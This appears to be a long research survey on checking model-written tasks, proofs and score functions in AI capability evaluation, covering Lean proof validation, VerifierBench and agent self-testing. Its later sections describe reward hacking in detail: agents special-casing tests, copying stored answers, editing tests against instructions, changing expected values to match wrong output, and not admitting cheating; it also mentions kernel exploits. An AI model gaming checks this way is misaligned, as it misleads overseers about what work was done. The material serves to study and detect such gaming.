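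Advanced mathematics is harder because many of its concepts are missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library. A model then has to write the definitions too, and a mistake in any of them changes the theorem. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested translation on material from 103 graduate textbooks. The best results were 9.8% for theorem statements and 16.7% for definitions. On about 700 items that depend on the longest chains of earlier definitions, the best model scored 2.6%. These were open-weight and fine-tuned models, and a current frontier model would probably score far higher. The scores are rough, since the model that judged faithfulness was right on only 75% of the theorem statements in a labelled test set.

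A formal check can sometimes replace the judge. If a trusted formal statement exists, a prover can try to show that the new one is equivalent to it. *Beyond Compilation* tests this on 183 pairs of accepted translations. Within the limits of its search, the prover established equivalence for 61.7% of all pairs and for 48.9% of those with different wording. Treating the remaining pairs as errors would therefore produce many false negatives. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) instead checks a statement against a set of auxiliary theorems, much as a test suite checks a program.

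No algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this task is harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. This is a worst-case result, so it does not predict how often a model will mistranslate an ordinary exercise.

### Specifications for programs

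Formal specifications of programs have the same weakness. Suppose the scientist specifies a median as a member of the list such that at least half the values are no larger than it and at least half are no smaller. The wrong median function from the section on test suites meets this specification for every non-empty list, and a subject could prove that it does. This proof is worse than a single well-chosen test, because it establishes with certainty only that the function meets the wrong requirement.

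A natural specification for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged also satisfies this specification, so the scientist has to think of each further requirement, such as size, speed and memory use, and write a separate clause for it.

Engineers who verify software professionally have long had this problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite industrial studies in which faulty specifications made up a substantial fraction of the defects found during proof attempts. They also mention seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, whose developers had to revise the specification many times to make it match the intended behaviour.

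Running the specification on examples catches some of these mistakes. A scientist can check that it accepts known correct outputs and rejects damaged ones, which is a mutation test applied to the specification. The median specification would fail this check on the list 1, 2, 3, 4, because it rejects the correct answer, 2.5.

### OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

The largest collection of model-written proofs is the set of 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. An unreleased model wrote them after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took about three hours of computation each with the resources of ChatGPT Pro. According to Xena, about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three papers, all without Lean code, over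 a sign error.

The Lean file accompanying a paper may prove something other than the paper's main result. Xena counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the main theorem. For example, Paper 194 proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more, but a score function that accepted it as proof of the conjecture would be recording a false positive.

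A formal proof can also differ from the paper's argument even when both are for the same theorem. Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not follow the argument in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still believes the Lean code reflects a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean proof is enough if a task asks only for a proof of the theorem, but if the task asks for a written argument that mathematicians can follow, a Lean proof based on a different argument cannot show that the written one is correct.

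Some statements take a lot of work to check. Xena describes the company Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed to understand its statement fill about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate of them. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false. That reasoning is weaker for a newly invented exercise, which might be easy to prove because of a mistake.

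A proof can also be too large for a checker to reach a verdict. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it, and confirmed that it compiled only after borrowing a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A score function that runs out of memory should record "no verdict".

### What the scoring software has to check

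A score function that only checks Lean's output for error messages can accept a theorem that has not been proved. Lean lets authors mark an unfinished step with the word `sorry`. It reports this only as a warning, and a theorem may depend on another theorem, in a different file, that contains a `sorry`. Authors can also add axioms, including false ones. The Lean Language Reference gives a two-line example that declares a false axiom and derives 2 = 5 from it.

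The command `#print axioms` reveals both problems by listing everything a theorem assumes without proof. The three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, are acceptable. An unfinished step appears as `sorryAx`. Another problem, according to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, is leaving the file with the main theorem out of the build, so that Lean never checks it.

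A submission can also prove a different theorem under the expected name, or redefine a symbol so that an easy statement looks like a hard one. For code from an untrusted source, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends a program called comparator. The person who sets the task writes a challenge file that contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. The subject submits a solution file. Comparator builds the solution in an isolated environment and then checks three things:

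- The proved statement matches the one in the challenge file exactly, including every definition it uses.
- The kernel accepts the proof. With the setting for untrusted submissions, several independently written kernels must accept it.
- The proof uses only the permitted axioms.

Checking proofs with more than one kernel guards against bugs in Lean itself. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* announced a fix for a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, even under comparator. An independent kernel, nanoda, did not have the same bug, although an attacker could have combined the Lean bug with a separate one in nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* lists three more kernel bugs that AI-assisted attacks had uncovered. The July bug took deliberate effort to exploit, so it is no reason to doubt proofs by people who were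 not trying to exploit it.

A model can learn during training to exploit a bug in a proof checker without anyone intending it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that in Lean versions before 4.20.0, the search command `apply?` could make Lean skip the kernel check without an error message. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Scoring software should therefore use a patched version of Lean and record the version number. The version also matters for fairness, because Lean and Mathlib change quickly, and a proof that compiled a few months ago may fail today.

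None of these safeguards can check whether the challenge file states the right theorem. In a Lean discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, one participant warned that generating challenge files automatically from an untrusted source such as an AI is an easy trap. In capability discovery, the scientist model writes the challenge file. A second model can look for mistakes in it, but when Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems, it found 91% of the labelled errors and only 24% of its warnings were correct. A person who knows Lean can usually check a short statement quickly, without reading the proof, if its definitions come from Mathlib. The Lean project's own benchmark, lean-eval, divides the work this way. New problems are carefully reviewed before they are added, and comparator checks the solutions.

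## Checkers written by the model that proposes the task

In capability discovery, the scientist model writes both the task and its score function, and writing the score function can be harder than solving the task. Suppose the task is to find an hour this week when three people are free to meet. The subject needs to find only one free hour, but the checker has to accept every free hour, however the subject writes it, and reject every hour when someone is busy. If the scientist stores only Tuesday at 10:00 as the correct answer, the checker will wrongly fail a subject that suggests another free hour.

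The scientist's misunderstandings also affect the score. If it overlooks weekly meetings, its solution will still pass its checker, because both treat those hours as free.

### An example solution and three failures

Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, describe a task format called Code-as-Task, which includes material for testing the checker. The model that proposes a task first tries out the tools in an environment, such as the order system of an online shop. It then writes four things:

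- an instruction for the subject
- a verification function, which inspects the final state and the subject's answer and returns 1 or 0
- an example solution, which should pass
- three failure cases, which should not

Software runs the example solution and the failure cases through the function, and discards the task if any of them gets the wrong score.

To find out what each part contributes, Zhou and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, write tasks for the online shop under three different filters:

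| What the model wrote | What the filter required | Drafts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and function | The function runs | 47.7% |
| The same, plus an example solution | The example also passes | 9.5% |
| The same, plus three failure cases | The example passes and the failures fail | 5.2% |

The same model then attempted tasks that had passed each filter, and one of the researchers labelled 50 attempts per variant by hand.

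Requiring an example solution removed many impossible tasks, such as returning an order that did not exist. The study counts a failure on an impossible task as a false negative, so false negatives fell. But false positives rose. Some functions were so lenient that a subject could pass by doing nothing. Any example solution passes such a function, while a strict function passes its example only if the model solved the task.

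Suppose that 40 of 1,000 drafts have a function that accepts anything and the other 960 have a strict one. All 40 lenient drafts pass the filter. If the model solves its own task in only 60 of the strict drafts, 100 drafts remain, and the share with lenient functions rises from 4% to 40%. The failure cases then remove the lenient drafts, because their functions accept the failures too.

Adding failure cases eliminated false positives in the labelled sample, but with none in 50 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The model wrote the failure cases itself, so they cover only mistakes it identified.

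Many false negatives remained, mostly because the instruction left something out. For example, an instruction might be "Help me return one of my latest orders", which doesn't specify the order. The example solution still passes because its author had a particular order in mind. Giving a solver only the instruction would expose the gap. The engineers who revised SWE-bench Pro tested their new instructions this way.

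A current model would probably need far fewer drafts per usable task. But the second filter favours lenient functions when a model often fails to solve its own tasks, which is likely if a scientist is probing a strong subject's limits. Filtering can also narrow the range of tasks. Llama 3.1 8B's tasks became more alike in difficulty, measured by the length of the example solution, while Llama 3.1 70B's kept roughly their original spread.

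Zhou and colleagues built the format for training, and it worked for that purpose despite the false negatives. Llama 3.1 8B's average success rate in four environments rose from 12.0% to 23.5% after training on its own tasks. An earlier method, in which the model judged its own attempts, raised the rate to only 12.9%. In that method, the model also proposed tasks without first exploring the environment, so the checkers may not explain the whole difference.

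### Newer models writing checkers for existing tasks

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) measures how well 19 newer models write checkers. It has 222 tasks from six existing agent benchmarks, including τ²-bench, AppWorld and SWE-bench Verified. An agent gets the instruction and environment a solver would get, and writes a program that returns PASS or FAIL. Yin and colleagues then run this program on submissions the agent has not seen, 4,993 in all.

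Of these, 1,566 are correct. They include the reference solution for each task, versions of it with different formatting, and solutions that take a different approach. The other 3,427 are wrong. Most are unfinished attempts, near misses or solutions that break something else. Another 798 are attacks, which exploit gaps in a check or fake a sign of success.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the percentage of correct submissions that a checker accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the percentage of wrong ones that it rejects. Both are averages over tasks. The benchmark's score is

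TPR + TNR − 100.

Kimi K3's checkers accepted 70.2% of the correct submissions and rejected 83.2% of the wrong ones, for a score of 53.4. Perfect checkers would score 100, and checkers that always gave the same verdict would score 0.

All 19 models ran in the same harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Scores ranged from 10.6 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini to 62.1 for GPT-6 Astra. Every model's checkers were better at rejecting wrong submissions (79.2% to 96.3%) than at accepting correct ones (21.1% to 70.2%). The averages over all models differ sharply by type of task:

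| What the checker inspects | Tasks | Correct submissions accepted | Wrong submissions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to software tools | 95 | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| The state of an environment | 80 | 27.7% | 85.2% |
| Changes to code | 47 | 40.2% | 90.6% |

On the state tasks, no model's checkers accepted even half of the correct submissions.

Most of these false rejections came from checkers that rejected every submission for their task. For the nine models where Yin and colleagues had verdicts on individual tasks, such checkers accounted for 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's false rejections. A checker that rejects everything also rejects every wrong submission, so it inflates the true negative rate.

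Four further sets of checkers by GPT-6 Astra allow an estimate of the size of this effect. In each set, 68 to 75 of the 222 checkers rejected everything. The published averages imply that the rest accepted about 97% of the correct submissions and rejected 89% to 92% of the wrong ones. Excluding checkers that accept nothing necessarily raises the acceptance rate, but anyone with a correct solution can find and discard them before use. Among the remaining checkers, accepting wrong work is the more common error.

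One task was to change the location in a user's profile without changing the name or email. GPT-5.6 Sol's checker could not read the profile as structured data and rejected all six correct submissions. Claude Opus 4.8's checker accepted all six but barely checked the name and email, so it also accepted 12 of the 18 wrong ones. Kimi K3's checker tested those fields too and accepted only two wrong submissions.

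Raising reasoning effort from low to high did little to help GPT-6 Astra, changing its score by +0.5 points in one harness and −1.3 in another. The harness mattered more for some models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.0 in the common harness and 66.2 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool, which was the best result in the study. On one shop task, the agent in Claude Code carried out the requested exchange and used the resulting database as the expected state, and its checker accepted all nine correct submissions. In the common harness, the same model's checker relied on an exchange that the agent had never managed to carry out, and it accepted none.

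These agents wrote checkers for other people's tasks. A scientist that invents its own task may write better checkers, because it doesn't have to infer what the task means and can choose one that is easy to check. It may also write worse ones, because nobody has tried its instructions before.

### Faults in the original checkers

The benchmarks' own checkers supplied the standard for these scores, so Yin and colleagues first audited them and the hidden submissions with six checks:

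- **Replay.** Run the original checker on every submission and compare its verdict with the intended label.
- **Repeatability.** Run it again from the same starting state. The verdict must not change.
- **Provenance.** Link each verdict to the exact submission and version of the checker that produced it.
- **Consistent labels.** Look for submissions to the same task that give the checker identical information but have opposite labels.
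- **Trivial checkers.** Confirm that the submissions would expose a checker that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution.
- **Mutation.** Damage one condition in the original checker. At least one submission must then get a different verdict.

The audit found faults in 45 of the original 267 tasks, about one in six, and the project excluded them. They included all 37 tasks taken from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. For 35 of those, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes, the reverse of the fault in SWE-bench Pro. In five tool-call tasks, the answer key contradicted the rules on which arguments a call may omit. The last three came from SWE-bench, where the grader misread some test output and gave full marks to an empty report, so a patch that changed nothing could pass.

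For the 222 remaining tasks, the hidden submissions exposed all 1,410 damaged checkers. The audit still cannot guarantee that the labels are correct. The original checker can agree with a wrong label from a person or program if both are based on the same misreading of the instructions.

### Why the agents' own tests missed the errors

The agents could write sample submissions and try their draft checkers on them. To see why this did not prevent the false rejections, Yin and colleagues read 16 faulty checkers that GPT-6 Astra had written for 12 tasks. Each checker enforced a condition that its task did not impose.

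For eight of the 16, the agent had tested only solutions that happened to meet the unnecessary condition. One checker, for a bug in Django, rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`, although the correct fix belongs in a file with that name. The agent's sample solution passed because it changed a different file, `query.py`, and more samples like it would have passed too. Wrong samples would not have exposed the problem either, since the checker was supposed to reject them.

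The agent submitted the other eight checkers even though no correct solution had passed them in its tests. One of these, for a banking task in τ²-bench, had a list of permitted tools, and the agent had left out a harmless query about a customer's past disputes. All nine correct submissions used that query, so the checker rejected them. The agent's own sample did not use it, but the test of that sample failed because the agent had used up its 20 permitted runs in the environment. The agent acknowledged in its final message that it had not finished testing.

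In the common harness, GPT-6 Astra used up its test runs on 77 of 127 tasks at high effort and on 4 at low effort. On 30 of the 32 τ²-bench tasks, the high-effort agent ran out before it had written a checker. A discovery system should therefore set aside some runs for testing the finished checker. Yin and colleagues also recommend this but did not test whether it reduces the errors. They chose the 16 checkers to explain known failures, so the even split between the two causes may not hold more widely.

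### Solving the task before it enters the archive

AC/DC, a system from the Japanese research company Sakana AI, builds on ACD. It creates a population of small models by merging the weights of existing ones, while a scientist model generates tasks that reveal the small models' different strengths (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*).

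AC/DC's prompt to the scientist requires score functions for mathematics and coding tasks to compute the correct answer. The scientist also has to attempt its own task. Software runs the score function on the attempt, and the scientist revises the task if this reveals an error. AC/DC then drops any new task that no model in the population solves and restores the task the scientist derived it from.

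This last filter removes checkers that reject everything, the main fault in VerifierBench. But it also removes sound tasks that are too hard for every model, so the archive can never show what all the models fail to do. Dai and colleagues lose little by this because they need tasks on which their models differ. A project that wants to record failures should instead review the tasks that every model fails, to find out whether the task or the models were at fault. The filter also keeps a faulty task if a single model passes it, which may happen because the model made the same mistake as the scientist.

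Several of the tasks that Dai and colleagues print as examples have faulty score functions. One task asks for a function that finds the longest common subsequence of two lists, which is the longest series of items that appears in both in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. One test uses the lists A, B, C, D, E and E, D, C, B, A, and expects A, B, C, D, E. The second list reverses the first, so the longest common subsequence is a single letter, and every correct function fails the test. Another test accepts only B, C, B, A, although B, D, A, B is just as long and also correct.

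The scientist had stored these results instead of computing them, despite the prompt. A better score function would test the defining properties of a correct answer:

```python
def is_subsequence(part, whole):
    items = iter(whole)
    return all(x in items for x in part)

ok = (is_subsequence(out, a) and is_subsequence(out, b)
      and len(out) == lcs_length(a, b))
```

Here `out` is the subject's result for the lists `a` and `b`, and `lcs_length` can be a slow program that tries every possibility. This check accepts every correct answer.

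Computing the answer does not prevent every error. In another printed task, the subject has to simplify (x + 3)(x − 3). The score function uses an algebra library to simplify both the original expression and the submission, then compares the results, so a subject can pass by submitting the original expression unchanged. In a third task, the subject has to calculate how long an object takes to fall 45 metres, to two decimal places, using 9.81 m/s² for gravity. The correct answer is 3.03 seconds, but the score function allows any error below 0.05. A subject that uses 10 instead of 9.81 gets 3.00 and passes.

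The scientist's own attempt would not reveal either problem, because a correct attempt passes. The project's human study would not reveal them either. Three reviewers judged 97.8% of about 45 generated tasks to be correct, but their instructions were to consider each task's definition and not its implementation, so the figure does not measure whether the score functions are correct.

### Learning a checker from labelled submissions

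If someone has already marked a set of submissions as right or wrong, software can search for a checker that reproduces the marks. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) has a model propose several small sets of Python functions, with each function testing one property of a submission. The search picks a promising set and shows a model examples that the set wrongly accepted or rejected. The model diagnoses the faults and writes improved versions, and the cycle repeats 20 times.

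The search favors small sets, and the final sets contained only one to six functions. The search also gives a bonus to any set that correctly classifies more than half of the correct submissions and more than half of the wrong ones, so a checker that rejects everything cannot get the bonus.

The largest improvement was on ComplexFuncBench, a benchmark of multi-step tool calls, where the search raised the F1 score of GPT-5.4's functions from 30.1 to 85.1 out of 100. The search had tuned these functions on outputs from one model, GPT-4.1. On outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, they scored 49.7, the same as the first draft scored on them. With the same change of outputs, the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro's functions fell from 96.4 to 74.3 on ComplexFuncBench, but only from 81.5 to 79.5 on IFBench, a test of following instructions.

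The transfer is probably uneven because many of the functions check an answer's format or internal consistency. These features may accompany correct answers in one model's outputs but not in another's. On a competition problem, a function without access to the correct answer can easily accept a well-formatted, consistent solution with a wrong result. A scientist that used this method would therefore have to retest its checkers for each new subject.

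The method also needs labels, which here came from the benchmarks' existing checkers. A newly invented task has no such checker. Having people label submissions might be worthwhile for a type of task with hundreds of variants, but scoring the attempts by hand would be quicker for an ACD family with two tasks. The resulting check is also not purely executable, because a language model first extracts the fields the functions need, such as the final answer or the equations, and a mistake in that step can change the verdict.

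### Agents that check their own solutions

Agents often write tests for their own solutions, and these tests can share the solution's mistakes, just as a scientist's checker can. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), Luo, Wei and colleagues followed ten agents doing command-line tasks. To find out whether a solution was correct before the agent began to check it, they rebuilt the environment as it stood when the agent first had a complete solution and ran the benchmark's official checker on it.

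The agents checked their solutions almost every time but detected only 61.43% of the wrong ones. A solution was wrong 92.65% of the time when the agent's check reported an error, but correct only 51.52% of the time when the check found none.

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, examined why the tests an agent writes for its own program can miss errors. Their 17 tasks involve the finite element method, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. They analysed 249 runs in which an agent submitted a program that then failed the independent evaluation. In 73.1% of these runs, the agent's tests left out relevant cases. In 70.3%, the agent relied on general properties, such as the symmetry of a matrix, that an incorrect program can also have.

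In 28.5% of the runs, the reference calculation in the agent's test shared an error or an unchecked assumption with the program. Kimi K3, for example, misinterpreted a material parameter the same way in both its program and the expected results. The program passed the model's own tests but failed four of the five independent checks. In another one-dimensional stress calculation, the agent began with a correct expected value, saw that its program disagreed, and replaced the value with one that matched the wrong output. Agents made this kind of adjustment in 12.0% of the runs.

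These percentages describe only failed submissions, so they are not rates for agents' tests in general. Three language-model judges assigned the categories. They disagreed about at least one label in 145 of the 249 runs, and a fourth model decided the disputed labels.

The agents in these studies accepted too much of their own work, while the checkers in VerifierBench rejected too much work by others. Both could happen because a checker tends to accept whatever fits its author's assumptions. The author's own wrong solution usually fits them, but a correct solution by someone else may not. If so, a discovery system should produce more false positives when one model is both scientist and subject, and more false negatives when the subject is a different model.

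Hamdi and colleagues also found that the best solver was not the best test writer. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs in 87.1% of single attempts, the highest rate of 15 models, but only 49.9% of its tests accepted the reference program and rejected the known faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rate for tests, at 82.6%. It may therefore be better to choose a model to write checkers based on how well it has done that task than on its general ability.

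In a further experiment, Astra wrote the programs and Fable tested them. Fable worked from the task description and could run the program but not read its source code. The estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8% for the pair, compared with 68.8% for Astra alone and 79.4% for Fable alone. But the models could not run their code when working alone, so separate roles are only one possible reason for the improvement.

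### Tests for a generated checker

These studies suggest what a checker should have to pass before anyone uses its scores:

- **It accepts a complete correct solution.** The solution should reach the checker in the same form as a subject's submission. One checker in VerifierBench required the raw text of a tool call to be in a particular format, but the agent had tested it only on calls that software had already interpreted. The checker then rejected every correct submission.
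- **It accepts other correct solutions.** These should vary whatever the instructions leave open, such as the order of the steps, the notation or the file that a patch changes. If the checker rejects one, someone should look for the sentence in the instructions that justifies the rejection.
- **It rejects wrong solutions.** The set should include an empty answer, an untouched environment, a copy of the question, and correct solutions with one important value changed. Accepting the reference is no evidence of strictness, as Scale AI found with its corrupted documents.
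- **A solver can pass from the instructions alone.** This solver should not have seen the example solution or the checker. If it fails, a person should find out whether the instructions are incomplete, the checker is wrong or the task is simply hard.
- **It gives the same verdict twice.** Each run should begin from a fresh copy of the starting state.
- **It reports its own breakdowns.** A crash should count as "no verdict", but under AC/DC's prompt it gives the submission a 0.

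The first test is easy to run and probably the most valuable. In the four sets of GPT-6 Astra checkers, between 85 and 100 of the 222 rejected at least one correct submission. About four in five of those rejected every correct submission, so testing them on a single correct solution would have revealed the fault.

A different model should write most of the test submissions, because those the scientist writes will tend to fit its own assumptions. The test submissions also need checking, as did the model-written repair tests for SWE-bench. When the checker disagrees with the label on a test submission, the instructions should determine which is wrong. Otherwise the scientist may change the label, as some of the finite element agents changed their expected values.

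Any later edit to the checker means running all the tests again. In 15 of the 249 failed finite element runs, the agent changed its program after the last test and submitted the untested version.

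## Agents that pass the check without doing the task

Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting the check instead of doing the intended task. It can be as simple as copying an answer left in the working folder, and the agent need not intend to deceive. Weak tests also let honest mistakes through, but a gap does more damage when an agent looks for it, because the agent can then exploit it every time.

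### Four routes to a pass

- **Special-casing known tests.** The submission recognises the test inputs and returns the expected results without a general method. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, describe a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs.
- **Reading stored answers.** The agent finds the solution in a file, in a project's history or on the internet. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GPT-5 had solved some hacking puzzles by looking up published walkthroughs.
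- **Altering the grader or its environment.** The agent changes the tests, the scoring code or something they depend on. In an experiment by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed the condition in a test it could not pass, despite an instruction not to modify the tests.
- **Satisfying a measurable stand-in for the goal.** The agent brings about the condition that the score function tests, but not the goal behind it. One of CAISI's tasks was to make a server unresponsive by exploiting a particular flaw. GPT-4o simply overloaded the server, and passed because the score function checked only whether the server still responded.

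### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

An agent can pass a check without doing the task, and without tampering with the grader or breaking into anything. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and labels them eastbound or westbound, and the model has to write a rule that explains the labels. For example, if train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train with a red car goes east".

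The basic checker applies the submission to the trains in the puzzle and compares the predicted labels with the given ones. A submission that only lists labels by train name, such as "train 0 goes east", passes this check although it contains no rule. Helff and colleagues therefore ran each submission again on a copy of the puzzle with new names for the trains and cars. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list of names fails because those names no longer exist. A program runs both checks, so they need no model judge.

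GPT-5 passed the basic check with a list on only 4 of the 1,000 puzzles, but the much smaller GPT-5 nano did on 368. On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano found a real rule on 3% and used a shortcut on 74%, so the basic check alone would have given it a score of about 77%. GPT-5 mini used no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. One of GPT-5's shortcuts looked like a general rule but named each car individually, so a quick reader could have missed it.

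Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning against checkers. No model they classed as trained without it used shortcuts, but three of the eight configurations they classed as trained with it didn't either. They also had to presume how OpenAI had trained its models. Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the basic checker and one with the renamed puzzles. After about 250 steps, the first copy's reward on the original puzzles kept rising while its reward on renamed ones levelled off. The gap reached about 3.5 points out of a possible 10, but stayed near zero for the second copy. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle and one small model, but it shows that training against a weak checker can lead a model to exploit it.

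### Whether a check can be gamed, and whether an agent gamed it

Attacking a checker can show whether it is open to gaming before any subject attempts the task. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) searches checkers for loopholes before anyone trains a model on them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes BenchJack, an auditing agent that tries to get the highest score on a benchmark without doing the tasks. A working exploit proves that the check can be gamed, but not that any earlier pass was dishonest. Failing to find an exploit does not prove that the check is safe.

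*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect whether an agent had gamed the check, using 154 programming problems. The agents could read and edit most of the tests. The three methods were running held-out tests, looking for edits to the test files, and having model judges read the submitted programs. People then reviewed the suspicious cases.

The hidden tests erred in both directions. Some honest programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one because they were slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's programs passed every test with a heuristic that did not solve the general problem. File edits were also ambiguous evidence of cheating. Gemini deleted the test script in six cases, apparently to tidy up, and its solution was correct each time.

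The model judges did best. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 caught every known case and raised one false alarm. But the sample had only 12 known cases, and people did not review every submission the automated methods had cleared.

Faulty tests made hacking much more common. Nine of the problems had tests that contradicted the instructions or accepted only one of several valid outputs. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers on four of those nine and on one of the other 145. So when an agent passes by hacking, that is also a reason to inspect the task, especially if a model wrote it.

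Agents' own accounts are poor evidence of whether they cheated. According to *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a 2026 report by Britain's AI Security Institute, models that had tried to cheat described this as wrong less than half the time when asked, and often did not mention the attempt in their written reasoning.

### Measured rates

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks that had loopholes but could be completed honestly, such as tracing a fault through service logs or making a program faster. One program recomputed the correct result on hidden data, and another detected exploits by applying fixed rules to the log of commands and file accesses. On the standard tasks, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Every model's rate rose on harder versions with the same loopholes, where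 rates ranged from 1.2% to 22.3%. A scientist looking for the limits of a subject's ability will tend to set harder tasks like these.

DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of only 0.6%. It shares its architecture and initial training with R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning. Its low rate fits Helff and colleagues' findings, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

Large differences in Thaman's results are more trustworthy than small ones. The design gives each model fewer than 100 scored attempts per type of task, so a single exploit should add at least one percentage point, yet some reported rates are as low as 0.3%.

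In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues changed tests to contradict the instructions, for example by requiring a function to return 5 where the instructions imply 4. The instructions told agents to stop and report such a conflict, so any agent that passed had violated them. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test, and 54% of those that required passing both the original test and one that contradicted it. On LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one altered test.

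More recent measurements cover newer models. The Frontier Hazard Tracker, from the security startup Gray Swan, includes 25 scenarios for reward hacking. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward-hacking rate. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* puts Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8% and Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, also found large differences between models.

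Two government institutes, AISI and CAISI, examined logs from their own capability evaluations. AISI used a model monitor to look for cheating attempts by five models in cybersecurity tasks, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports each model's rate. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, counts only the cheating in CAISI's logs that produced a pass.

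| Measurement | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Hacking Benchmark | Rules detect an exploit, whether or not the result is correct | 0% to 22.3% |
| ImpossibleBench | The agent passes a test that contradicts the instructions | 1% to 92% for GPT-5 with visible tests, depending on the tasks and the wording of the instructions |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | The agent cheats in one of 25 scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8% |
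| CheatBench | The agent takes a shortcut such as copying a hidden answer | 11% to 78% |
| AISI's cyber evaluations | A model monitor detects an attempt, successful or not | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| CAISI's past evaluations | Cheating produces a pass, and a person confirms it | 0.1% to 4.8%, by benchmark and type |

These rates are not comparable because they count different events. CAISI found many failed attempts, such as editing tests that the grader restored before scoring. AISI's method would count such attempts, but Hamin and Edelman's percentages exclude them.

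The opportunities to cheat also differ, since ImpossibleBench offers no honest way to pass, while Thaman's agents could have done the work. Even for a single model, the rate depends on the scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time in Gray Swan's scenarios, where it ranked sixth, and 11% of the time in CheatBench, where it ranked first.

The measured rate of cheating can also depend on whether it is a share of all runs or only of successful ones. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites an audit of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro by Cursor, a coding software company. A model judged that 63% of Opus 4.8's successful attempts had retrieved a known solution. CAISI found this kind of lookup in only 0.1% of its runs, but it counted failed runs too and tested older models on a different benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

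Hacking also has no consistent relation to capability. Zhong and colleagues generally found more hacking in stronger models, AISI found no clear trend, and Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps between visible and hidden test results for stronger models. For capability discovery, the relevant rate is how often the subject hacks the scientist's own tasks, which a published benchmark cannot measure.

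### What to write in the record

Suppose a subject attempts a task five times under ACD's rule, which requires three successes. It does the task properly twice and copies a stored answer three times. If the copies count as successes, the score is five out of five and the task becomes a discovered capability. If they count as failures, the score is two out of five and the task does not qualify. Discarding them leaves a score of two out of two.

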